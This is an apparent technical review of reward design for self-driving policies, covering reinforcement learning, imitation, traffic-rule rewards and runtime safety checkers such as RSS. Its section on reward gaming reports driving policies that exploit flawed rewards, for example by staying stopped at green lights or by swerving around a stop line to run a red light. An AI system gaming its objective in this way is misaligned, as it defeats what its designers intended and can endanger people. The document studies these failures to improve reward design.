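A penalty for running red lights can fail when the light stays red for a long time, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Gigaflow discounted them by 0.1% for every 0.3-second step. Suppose the rest of a drive is worth 3 points and the penalty for running a red light is 1 point. The policy loses about 0.1 points by waiting 10 seconds, so it waits. If the wait is longer than about two minutes, the policy loses more than 1 point and does better by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore capped red lights at 10 seconds in training. They report that the policy still waited at longer lights in tests.

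A policy can learn to keep a following distance without a written rule if it sometimes hits a vehicle that brakes, but the distance it learns depends on the simulator's physics. Vehicles in Gigaflow brake at no more than 5 m/s² and choose a new action every 0.3 seconds. With those values for the car and the van, the safe-gap formula gives 6 metres at 20 m/s, compared with 35 metres in the running example. The penalty for harsh braking would encourage a somewhat longer gap, but no part of the reward specifies 35 metres.

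The policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan with responsive traffic, up from the previous best of 92.2, and it also beat earlier systems in CARLA and in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. (Jaeger and colleagues object that the Waymax test gave the policy a destination taken from the human driver's path, which can reveal the right lane.) Of 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, the researchers judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

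The paper's most quoted figure is more than 3 million km between incidents, which the researchers compare with a US average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison provides little evidence about safety on real roads, because every vehicle in the test was a copy of the same policy set to drive cautiously, and the researchers had removed the random disturbances used in training.

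### Simpler rewards at larger scale

Jaeger and colleagues avoid most of the weights. At each step, CaRL's reward is

progress × soft penalties − terminal penalty

Progress is the percentage of the route completed in that step, and each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1. The speeding factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. In a 50 km/h zone, driving at 51 km/h gains 2% more progress per second, but the speeding factor multiplies that progress by 0.875, so speeding loses reward. This holds for any limit above 8 km/h and requires no weight tuning. CaRL obeyed nuPlan's speed limits better than the recorded human drivers did, scoring 98.7 with replayed traffic compared with their 96.5.

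Serious violations end the simulation. In CARLA, these include collisions, running a red light and passing a stop sign without fully stopping. This removes the incentive to run a long red light, because a car that does so collects no later rewards.

Ending the run is a weaker penalty when the car has little reward left to earn. On nuPlan, the car can finish its route before the 15 seconds are up, and a crash after that loses it no further reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. They fixed this by adding a bonus for every moment the car keeps going without a serious violation.

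After 300 million training steps in CARLA, CaRL scored 64 out of 100 on long routes with staged hazards. Roach, an earlier planner trained with a more detailed reward, scored 22. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it had advance information about which hazard was coming.

How well a simple reward works depends on how much data the policy gets. With small batches of experience, policies trained on Roach's detailed reward scored 34 points, while those trained on CaRL's simple reward scored 21. With batches four times as large, CaRL's reward led to a score of 38, while policies trained on Roach's barely drove and scored 2. Uddin and colleagues found that a reward given only for events such as crashes did worse than a detailed one, but they trained for just 500,000 steps. Detailed rewards probably help a policy that has little experience and hinder one that has a lot, which would explain both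 findings.

### Learning from camera images

Gigaflow and CaRL receive the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator. *ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a policy on real camera images and, like them, uses no human demonstrations. For each recorded scene, a program scores 16,384 possible four-second paths, and training makes the policy more likely to choose the high-scoring ones. The method resembles Hydra-MDP, except that Hydra-MDP also imitates human drivers.

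Each path's score is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. A multiplier lowers the score if the path causes a collision, leaves the road, goes the wrong way or runs a red light. The score has no term for speed limits or stop signs.

ZTRS roughly matched planners that learn partly by imitation. It scored 45.5 on Navhard, a set of difficult scenes, against 45.3 for the best of those planners. In a closed-loop simulator, it scored 28.9 against 28.6 overall, but 11.0 against 14.3 in the most extreme scenarios. When training scored one sampled path at a time instead of every path, the score on ordinary scenes fell from 85.3 to 75.0.

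ZTRS learns from rewards, but not by the trial and error described above, because the policy never drives during training. It picks a path for a recorded scene, gets a score, and moves on to another scene, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes.

On ordinary scenes, the planner scored 99.8 for obeying traffic lights, but a simple baseline that receives only the car's own motion, with no camera, scored 99.6. Few of the test scenes can have required the planner to notice a red light.

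The table sets out the traffic rules in each reward.

| Rule | Gigaflow | CaRL in CARLA | CaRL on nuPlan | ZTRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Fixed penalty | Ends the run | None | Multiplier |
| Stop sign | Unclear | Ends the run | None | None |
| Speed limit | None | Soft penalty | Soft penalty | None |
| Driving on the wrong side | Fixed penalty | No reward for progress | No reward for progress | Multiplier |
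| Following distance | None | One-second collision forecast | One-second collision forecast | Time to collision |
| Giving way | None | None | None | None |

CaRL's collision forecast assumes that everyone holds their current speed for one second. The car and the van are both travelling at 20 m/s, so the forecast predicts no collision at any gap. Ye and colleagues' collision loss has the same weakness. None of these rewards includes the 35-metre rule. A developer could add it, but these experiments don't show how well a policy would learn it.

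### How policies game the reward

A policy learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if the designers never intended it. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking. Roach's reward function rewarded the car for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and green for short ones. Jaeger and colleagues found that some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green, because it would soon be red again and standing still would then earn the full reward with no risk of a crash. Many of these policies later stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching green lights, apparently to arrive during the next red.

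If a reward contains only penalties for crashing and leaving the road, a car in traffic that reacts to it does best by never moving. Jaeger and colleagues point out that BC-SAC, an earlier method with such a reward, learned to drive partly because it also imitated human drivers.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with models about a tenth of the size. Their simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to move into the oncoming lane, drive around the line and run the red light.

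The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed 16% to this trick. In the other 84%, the policy followed the rule it had learned in training, but CARLA defined a violation differently. Training did not penalize a car that had crossed the line before the light changed, whereas CARLA also counted cars that had not yet fully entered the junction.

The nuPlan benchmark's score ignores red lights and stop signs, so a planner can score higher by driving through them. Jaeger and colleagues left out the penalties for both when they trained CaRL for nuPlan, partly because the recordings often show human drivers crossing the marked lines, either because of labelling errors or because the drivers really did cross them. CaRL's score of 91 on nuPlan is therefore not evidence that it stops at red lights.

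Designers usually respond by closing the loophole. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction itself on red, so going around the line no longer helps. CaRL's reward removes a whole class of loopholes. Its total is capped at 100% of the route, so waiting at a light adds no reward, and it doesn't prescribe a target speed or position that might be wrong. Designers still have to find the remaining loopholes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this by repeatedly training policies and watching videos of the failures.

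Training gives a policy no incentive to follow a rule if there is no penalty for breaking it. Sisask and colleagues gave no penalty at stop lines, which they treated as give-way lines because give-way lines are far more common in Tartu. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one case.

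The policy did somewhat better with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing and avoided driving in front of 85% of those already walking, mostly by passing behind them. It had learned part of the rule by avoiding collisions, but Sisask and colleagues still call its behaviour inconsistent.

### From the simulator to the road

None of the driving results above come from real roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about self-play policies in the physical world until someone transfers one there, and Jaeger and colleagues leave that transfer to future work. Uddin and colleagues moved their policy between simulated towns, succeeding on 85% of drives in one and 100% in another, but they have not tried it in a real car.

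Part of the gap is in what the car senses. A simulated policy usually gets a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. *Pictura* (2026) notes that very few on-board sensors, if any, can supply that information. Sisask and colleagues plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to their simulator, because their current policies assume a perfect view of their surroundings. Training on images would help, but producing them slows the simulator down, and reinforcement learning needs billions of steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains from images with DAgger, a method in which the policy drives and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it encounters. DAgger needs less experience than learning from rewards.

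Simulated physics also differ from real physics. In early versions of the Tartu simulator, cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible for a real car, until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. They also had to vary how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration. Without that variation, their policies made no meaningful progress even in CARLA, another simulator.

Other drivers may be the hardest part to simulate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps, then tested them both among copies of themselves and among vehicles that follow a standard traffic formula, the Intelligent Driver Model. More self-play did not close the performance gap between the two tests, whether the reward was simple or detailed. The paper does, however, credit Gigaflow's random penalty weights with producing more robust policies. *DriveZero* (2026) found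 no consistent advantage in letting the policy control up to ten other vehicles as well as its own car, even with twice as many training updates.

Training on more varied roads reduces collisions, up to a point. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained without human data on 10 maps caused collisions in 42.8% of tests in which formulas controlled the other vehicles. The figure fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. Training on 50,000 maps did not reduce at-fault collisions further.

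*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. The Tartu junctions show how this could happen. When a car on the side road met one on the main road, the side-road car went first 59% of the time. Copies of the policy can settle who goes first by any habit they share, and they never collided, but a person on the main road expects the side-road car to wait.

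Penalising a car for failing to give way requires calculating whether it has given way, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general method for this. They suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers instead.

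## Imitation combined with reinforcement learning

Recordings of ordinary traffic show people giving way at side roads thousands of times, but contain very few near-misses or recoveries from a mistake. Many research groups therefore use imitation to teach ordinary driving and reinforcement learning to teach how to handle near-misses and recoveries.

Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo made this case in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). They argue that a policy trained on reward alone can be technically safe but unnatural, and can struggle to make progress where other drivers expect it to follow a convention. Writing the conventions into the reward is difficult because nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving, and policies tend to exploit the flaws in a poor one. If the policy learns the conventions through imitation instead, the reward can have only a few terms.

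### The combined objective

Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected total reward + k × average log-probability of the recorded actions

The first term comes from the simulator and the second from the recordings. For each recorded moment, training calculates the probability that the policy would take the human's action, and adjusts the weights to increase it. k sets how much resemblance to the human counts.

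Both terms act on the policy in situations that people met often, but if no recording contains a situation, the imitation term gives no direct guidance and the policy's behaviour depends on the reward. The recorded driver followed the van at 20 m/s with a 30-metre gap, so the imitation term favours doing the same. The car will drop back only if the reward includes the 35-metre safe gap and gives it enough weight to overcome the recordings.

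Developers can apply the imitation and reinforcement learning terms together or one after the other. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the sequential version, in which developers first train a policy by imitation and then refine it while limiting how far it can move from the original policy. This limit helps preserve both the skills and the bad habits learned by imitation, so a policy that learned to roll through stop signs will keep doing so unless the reward strongly discourages it.

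### Waymo's BC-SAC

Lu and colleagues' method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In soft actor-critic, one network estimates the future reward of each action and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. They trained BC-SAC with eight updates based on reward for every update based on the recordings.

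The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of driving in San Francisco. The team cut them into ten-second segments and used 6.4 million of these for training. Most such segments are uneventful. To find the hard ones, the team trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled segments to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash, or nearly crash, if it drove the segment in simulation. They used the predictions to select the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of another 4 million segments.

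The reward has two parts. The collision part is zero while the nearest vehicle is at least 1 metre away, and falls to −1 as the gap closes. The off-road part starts to fall 1 metre inside the edge of the road and reaches −2 at 1 metre beyond it. Neither part covers traffic law, progress or comfort. Like Ye and colleagues' collision loss, the collision part would not penalise the car for following 1 metre behind the van.

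The team compared BC-SAC with behaviour cloning, soft actor-critic alone, and MGAIL, a stronger imitation method that trains in the simulator to produce drives that are hard to tell from human ones. A drive counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road within the ten seconds. The table gives failure rates and progress for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments, with progress measured as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

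| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Progress (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

(The "all" segments come from a different set of recordings, which may be why some methods did worse on them than on the hardest half.)

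On the hardest 1% of segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 40% less often than the policy trained on reward alone. The gap to MGAIL is larger than the variation between the three training runs of each policy. On all segments, BC-SAC did slightly worse than MGAIL, but that difference could be due to chance. BC-SAC also covered only about 88% of the human's distance, a loss too large to be chance but unsurprising when only the imitation term encourages the policy to move. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the policy much less safe, but a large one made the policy worse.

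The results for other training sets support the idea that reward matters most where examples are scarce. When the policies were trained on all 6.4 million segments, only a tiny share of the data came from hard scenes. On the hardest 1% of scenes, MGAIL failed 7.28% of the time and BC-SAC 3.72%. When they were trained only on the hardest 1%, the figures were 4.24% and 3.61%, close enough that variation between runs could account for the difference. Choosing harder recordings therefore brought some of the same benefit as adding a reward. Behaviour cloning's failure rate on the hardest scenes fell from 9.74% to 5.79% when it was trained on only the hardest tenth of the data.

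### The rules nobody rewarded

Lu and colleagues also sorted failures by cause in 80 scenarios sampled from the hard slices. The counts for each policy add up to 40, so they show the mix of causes but not how often each policy fails.

| Cause of failure | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping something at the side | 16 | 8 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Leaving the road | 8 | 2 |
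| Running a red light | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong lane or bad merge | 0 | 7 |
| Being hit after departing from the recorded drive | 6 | 15 |

Clipping and leaving the road, which the reward penalised, make up a much smaller share of BC-SAC's failures, but bad-lane failures rose from none to seven. The reward doesn't penalise BC-SAC for moving into another lane until it comes within a metre of a vehicle or the road edge. It could therefore avoid penalties by changing lanes, and only its imitated habits discouraged it from doing so. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy inherits rule-following from imitation and that a few failures come from having no explicit reward for it.

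The counts leave out most violations because they include running a red light or driving in the wrong lane only if it ended in a collision, so running a red light at an empty junction would not be counted. The last row is partly an artefact of the replayed traffic, which could not brake for a car whose position differed from the recording.

BC-SAC was a research project, and its results don't describe the system in Waymo's robotaxis. The team suggested adding traffic rules to the reward as a natural extension, and noted that the method would also work with a rule-based fallback layer on top.

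### How much reward, and where to put it

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the proportions of imitation and reinforcement learning. They used camera recordings of dense traffic to build photorealistic 3D copies of real streets, where a policy could drive and receive the images its cameras would have captured. The policy first learned to drive by imitation from 2,000 hours of recordings, then alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation.

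On 337 test scenes, training on imitation steps alone led to a collision rate of 22.9%, and training on reward steps alone led to 14.3%. With two reward steps for each imitation step the rate was 13.7%, with four it was 8.9%, and with eight it rose to 12.5%. Compared with the policy trained on imitation alone, the one trained on reward steps alone strayed about 45% further from the human path, and the one trained on the four-to-one mixture strayed 8% further.

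The evidence that mixing helps is fairly convincing, but the evidence for the exact ratio is weaker. Four-to-one and eight-to-one differ by about 12 collisions, and the team appears to have compared the ratios on the same scenes it used for its headline result. "Reward alone" is also not quite accurate, because that policy started from imitation and its reward penalised only collisions and large departures from the human's path and heading. If the recorded driver cut across a solid line, a policy that kept to its lane could lose reward for departing from the driver's path.

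In *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, a model trained by imitation proposes several plans, and a separate model trained by reinforcement learning chooses among them. The second model estimates each plan's progress and risk. If any plans fall below a risk threshold, it chooses among those based on progress; otherwise, it tries to minimise risk. This closely resembles a runtime checker with a fallback, except that the risk estimate is learned and forms part of the policy.

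In the Waymax simulator, the imitation model's top-ranked plan led to a collision in 41.3% of scenes, compared with 16.8% for the plan CIMRL chose. But CIMRL left the road in 21.7% of scenes, compared with 14.2% for the imitation model. Booher and colleagues call the off-road result competitive, although the rate rose by about half. They blame the imitation model, whose proposed destinations swing off the road as small errors in the car's heading build up.

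That explanation suggests a general limit of this design, since the second model can only choose among the plans the first one proposes. If every proposed plan stays 30 metres behind the van, no amount of reward will produce a lawful gap. Nuro addressed this by adding plans from hand-written heuristics. The paper tests CIMRL on 30,000 of Nuro's own scenes and reports those results only relative to plain imitation. Without the hand-written plans, CIMRL cut collisions to 82% of the baseline and got stuck 55% as often. With them, it got stuck far less (17% of the baseline) but collided slightly more than without them (88%). The team later ran such policies on public roads but gives no results from those drives.

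The RAD team moved to a similar arrangement in *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *RAD-2* trained a plan generator on about 50,000 hours of human driving and used reward to train a second network that ranks the generator's plans. It also used the simulated drives to refine the generator. On 512 scenes chosen for their collision risk, the collision rate was 23.4%, compared with 53.3% for the best imitation planner tested, and the at-fault collision rate was 9.2%, compared with 26.4%. On another 256 risky scenes, RAD-2's collision rate was 25.0% and the original RAD's was 28.1%. RAD's rate had been 8.9% on its own test scenes, so collision rates from different test sets are hard to compare.

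This reward also has no term for traffic law. One part depends on the time to a predicted collision, so it has the same weakness as CaRL's forecast. The other part is highest when the car covers 105% to 110% of the recorded driver's distance, after some clipping of the recorded path. Because the reward doesn't account for the speed limit, this part may reward speeding wherever the human was already driving at the limit.

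### Three rules from the Highway Code

In a November 2026 experiment, Dagda and colleagues put the traffic rules themselves into the reward. Their policy is a small vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text. It first learned by imitating a program that followed routes around several towns in the CARLA simulator, using about 20,000 images and the matching controls.

A second vision-language model, which stays fixed during training, labels each image with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is crossing. A logic program uses these facts to determine which of three UK Highway Code rules apply and what they require.

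| Rule | What the program requires |
|---|---|
| Safe speed | A speed no higher than the lowest of four thresholds, for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility |
| Following distance | A gap of at least the base stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle |
| Road-user priority | The car starts to slow when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority |

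All three are simplifications. The distance rule applies only the largest factor, so fog on an icy road requires no more space than the worse of the two conditions would alone. The priority rule requires only that the car begin to slow, so a car can satisfy it without letting anyone cross.

For each image, training then tries four candidate actions close to the one the policy prefers. A simple model of the car's motion projects each a short way ahead, and the logic program checks the result. The reward is

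average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules passed − squared difference from the expert's action

Each rule that applies scores +1 if the action passes and −1 if it fails. If only one rule applies, passing scores 2.05 more than failing. Going from full throttle to none adds 1 to the imitation penalty, so whenever a change of throttle would be enough to pass, obeying the rule scores higher than copying the expert.

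The difficulty comes when none of the candidates passes. Suppose the car is behind the van, only the following-distance rule applies, and the expert's throttle setting was 0.4. Training compares each candidate's reward with the average of the four and makes those above it more likely. The table shows what happens if easing off to 0.1 is enough to pass and if it isn't.

| Throttle | Reward if 0.1 passes | Compared with average | Reward if none passes | Compared with average |
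|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.01 | −0.50 | −1.01 | +0.02 |
| 0.4 | −1.00 | −0.49 | −1.00 | +0.03 |
| 0.3 | −1.01 | −0.50 | −1.01 | +0.02 |
| 0.1 | +0.96 | +1.48 | −1.09 | −0.06 |

In the second case all four candidates fail the rule equally, so only the imitation penalty separates them. Training then makes easing off slightly less likely, although it was the right thing to do. A car that loses 0.5 m/s every second by coasting would need about 1.6 seconds to satisfy the 35-metre rule from the running example. If the program looks ahead less than that, coasting earns no credit. Scoring the candidates by margin would avoid this problem.

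Dagda and colleagues tried three versions of the learning algorithm. One of them, GRPO, also divides each comparison by the spread of the four rewards. In the example, this changes +1.48 to +1.73 and −0.06 to −1.72, making the misleading signal about as strong as the useful one. Dr. GRPO, which omits this step, did best in the experiment. The researchers credit the omission with making training less erratic. The example is consistent with that explanation, but it illustrates only one way this could happen.

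### What the pass rate conceals

The team tested the policies on about 3,600 more images. Dr. GRPO raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. The individual scores range from −1, when the policy breaks the rule every time it applies, to +1, when the policy never breaks it.

| Measure | Imitation only | With Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
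| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Road-user priority | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The imitation-only policy passed 92.9% of the time overall but failed the priority rule every time. The overall pass rate stayed high because only a small share of situations involved a pedestrian or cyclist who had priority. That rate alone would therefore make the policy look fairly law-abiding.

Compliance with the safe-speed rule shows a similar gap. The imitation-only policy obeyed the rule every time in clear weather and on wet roads, but only 43.6% of the time on ice. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which did not always comply with the rules. Adding the reward raised compliance on ice to 100%, a clear example of a written rule correcting behavior learned by imitation.

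Following distance improved least. A score of 0.80 means that the policy still broke the rule in about 10% of the cases where it applied, down from about 13%. Elsewhere the paper gives a violation rate of 5.9% for the same method, without explaining the difference. The paper attributes the slow progress to the changing movements of other vehicles, but the all-or-nothing scoring may also have contributed.

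There are two reasons to be careful with the perfect scores. First, the same logic program, using the same kind of image analysis, set the reward and scored the test. If the image model misses a pedestrian, the priority rule isn't triggered, so the policy gets no penalty in training and no recorded violation in the test. Second, the policy only predicted its next five actions from recorded images and never drove, so it is unclear whether it would stay compliant once its own actions had changed the scene.

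### What taught the policy to give way?

Dagda and colleagues retrained the policy three times, leaving a different rule out of the reward each time, to find out what each rule contributed. They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers, with little transfer between rules.

| Rules in the reward | Priority | Safe speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
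| Without priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Following distance fits their conclusion. Violations rose to 8.0% when that rule was missing and hardly moved otherwise.

The priority rule doesn't fit this pattern. Before reinforcement learning, the policy broke the rule every time. After training with no reward for giving way, it broke the rule 6.1% of the time, so it appears to have learned nearly all of the behaviour from something other than that reward. Removing the speed rule while keeping the priority rule raised priority violations almost as much as removing the priority rule itself.

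The paper doesn't state what the percentages are out of. If they are shares of all test images, 6.1% could be most of the occasions on which someone had priority, and the apparent transfer would largely disappear. But then a rate of 5.4% would mean that the policy usually failed to give way when the reward included the rule for giving way but not the speed rule. Neither reading fits well with the conclusion that the policy learns each behaviour from its own rule. A more natural conclusion is that it learned to give way partly by learning to slow down.

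All three rules favour a slower car. Slowing lowers the speed, lengthens the gap and is exactly what the priority rule tests for. The reward contains nothing for reaching the destination, so only the imitation penalty discourages needless braking. When driving straight, the Dr. GRPO policy braked 38.7% of the time, against about 30% for the other two versions, and accelerated 4% of the time against about 10%. It was also the only version with a perfect priority score. (The policy outputs throttle and steering, and the paper doesn't explain where coasting ends and braking begins.)

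Another explanation is that the policy became a better imitator. After the first stage, its average throttle error was 47% of the full range. Reinforcement learning cut that to about 20%, with or without the priority rule, because the reward also penalises differences from the expert. If the program driving the demonstration car slowed for pedestrians, a policy that copied it more accurately would slow too. A run with the imitation penalty and no rules at all could separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

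A habit of braking helps a car obey any rule it can satisfy by slowing down. It won't help the car learn which lane to turn from or when it may pass a school bus, so the result might not extend to rules like these.

### Driving in closed loop with rules in the reward

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research (2026) let a camera-based policy drive in CARLA and penalised it for running red lights and stop signs. They first trained a vision-language model by imitation on about 3.1 million samples, then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that corrects the model's planned path and speed. The reward comes from CaRL.

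On 36 long routes, the imitation-only model completed none successfully. With the corrections, it succeeded on nine. Its driving score, which combines distance and violations, rose from 18.4 to 39.9 out of 100, compared with 64 for CaRL, which doesn't have to work from images. The improvement required long training. After 10 million simulated steps with small batches, the score was 12.7, lower than before reinforcement learning began. The full run took 100 million steps and about six days on 40 GPUs.

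A second benchmark, with 220 short routes, groups results by the ability each scenario requires. SimLingo is an imitation-only system built on the same base model as one version of CLEAR, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of the effect of adding reinforcement learning.

| Ability | SimLingo | CLEAR, same base model |
|---|---|---|
| All routes completed successfully | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
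| Overtaking | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Emergency braking | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |

CaRL's reward has no term for giving way, yet the score for it rose by nearly 16 points. The traffic-sign score fell by nearly 15 points, even though failing to stop at a stop sign ended the run. Shi and colleagues report the overall gain but don't discuss this drop. A car can also fail a traffic-sign scenario by hitting something at the junction, so the policy may not have become worse at obeying stop signs. Still, this is the nearest thing to a closed-loop test of adding traffic rules to an imitation-trained policy, and the score fell most in the category closest to those rules.

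Other recent systems rely more on recorded driving to teach traffic rules. *AXE* (2026), an entry to a closed-loop driving challenge, ends a training run after violations such as collisions, leaving the road and crossing boundaries. Its extra labels during imitation cover collisions, the drivable area and progress, so it would have to learn to obey traffic lights mainly by copying drivers. In *PerlAD* (2026), performance fell when the researchers removed an auxiliary reward term. They credit this term with teaching behaviour that rule-based rewards had not fully captured, such as obeying traffic signs.

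*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) bases part of its reward on how well the policy's plan agrees with human raters' preferences in 479 scenarios. This means developers don't have to write down every exception, but a set this small will include few rare rules.

Simulating camera images also takes a lot of computation, which is a further obstacle. *OPTED* (2026) reports that no one has yet demonstrated this kind of reinforcement learning at the scale that superhuman driving would require. It instead trains a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simulator that renders no images. The camera-based policy, already trained by imitation, then drives in a visual simulator while the teacher corrects it, much as the expert does in DAgger.

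*DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, trains a camera-based planner to imitate a teacher that learned entirely from reward. In the company's tests, this worked better than imitating people, provided that the teacher also demonstrated alternative routes through each scene. On one standard benchmark, the planner scored 95.3 and the human driver scored 94.8. This result seriously challenges the idea that a policy needs human examples to drive well. But the comparison may favor the planner, because it learned to rank its plans using targets from the same family of scoring formulas as the benchmark, and a person may lose points for crossing a line to get around a road worker.

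## The case for checking every plan at runtime

Driving well takes judgement that nobody has fully written down, but checking one plan against one rule can be simple. The safe-gap formula, for example, fits on one line, and an engineer can read it, test it and prove things about it, whereas nobody can read a learned policy's weights that way. Advocates of runtime checking therefore leave the judgement to the policy and put the most important rules in a small separate component.

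Much of the case comes from Mobileye and from researchers in formal methods, who prove that systems meet written specifications. Both want a guarantee that holds whatever the policy does, so that developers can retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof. Mobileye's researchers add that if a self-driving car kills someone, people need to know why, and the reason is rarely clear when the policy was learned from data.

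### Why a crash penalty teaches so slowly

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give a statistical reason for not relying on reward alone. Their example is learning to overtake. Each drive earns −r if the car crashes and otherwise between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes. If the probability of a crash is p, crashes lower the average reward by p × r.

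Suppose the crash penalty r is 100 points and a careful policy crashes once in a million drives. It then loses an average of 0.0001 points per drive to crashes. A reckless policy that crashes ten times as often loses 0.001 points, but it gains 0.01 if it completes one more overtake in every hundred drives and each overtake earns a point. Training will therefore favor the reckless policy. For crashes to matter, p × r, where p is the probability of a crash per drive, must be at least as large as the ordinary rewards, so r must be at least about 1/p, which is a million here.

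A penalty that large corrects the incentive but makes the average reward very hard to measure. Training can only estimate the average from a sample of drives, and the number it needs depends on the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. With rare crashes, the variance is about p × r². If r is 1/p, this is 1/p, or a million, compared with at most 1 without crashes. Estimating the average reward to within about 0.1 would take 100 drives without crashes and 100 million with them.

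Even a million drives give a poor estimate of the crash rate for a policy that crashes once per million drives on average. About 37% of such batches contain no crash, so the policy looks perfectly safe, and about 26% contain two or more, so it looks at least twice as dangerous as it is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a stricter target of one crash in a billion drives. They consider subtracting a baseline from the reward, a standard way to reduce variance, but conclude that this only shifts the difficulty to estimating the baseline, which is just as hard. Any learning algorithm also needs about 1/p drives, on average, to see a single crash, where p is the probability of a crash on each drive.

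The argument assumes that training penalises only crashes and that dangerous situations are as rare in training as on the road. Developers can change both. If they penalise following too closely, and the policy does so in a tenth of its drives, a penalty of about 10 is enough and the variance falls to about 10. They can also fill the simulator with hard cases. If one simulated drive in a hundred then ends in a crash, and they reduce the penalty to offset the extra crashes, the average reward stays the same but the variance is about 100 instead of a million.

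Most of the reinforcement learning described earlier does one or both of these, so the variance argument is much weaker against it than against training on crashes alone. The argument remains strong for dangers that nobody thought to simulate and that no smaller penalty warns of. There is little direct evidence on this. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, trained motorway policies with a sparse reward and with a dense one that also penalised short following distances, and found no significant difference in how training converged. But in the first third of training without a checker, their policy crashed or left the road in almost every drive, whereas the variance argument is about rare crashes.

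### Taking safety out of the reward

The 2016 paper's solution is to split the driving policy in two. The learned part outputs what the paper calls "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle (give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it). A conventional planner scores possible paths by how well they match these outputs and looks for the best one that also meets hard constraints. For instance, the path may not leave the road or come close to where another vehicle will be at nearly the same moment. Even if the learned part's outputs call for pushing into a gap, the planner will not choose a path that breaks a constraint.

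Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this on a double merge, where vehicles arrive from the left and right and many need to switch sides. They describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and they give no crash rates.

Their 2017 paper supplies a fuller set of constraints, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It puts the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, built on five rules:

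- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, but the car could still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want the rules to allow normal driving. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would be careful but would block traffic.

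RSS turns the first rule into the safe-gap formula and defines a "proper response" for when the gap becomes too short. During the response time, the car may accelerate, up to an assumed limit. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car stops. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The checker can use this response as the definition of recovery that a hard limit requires.

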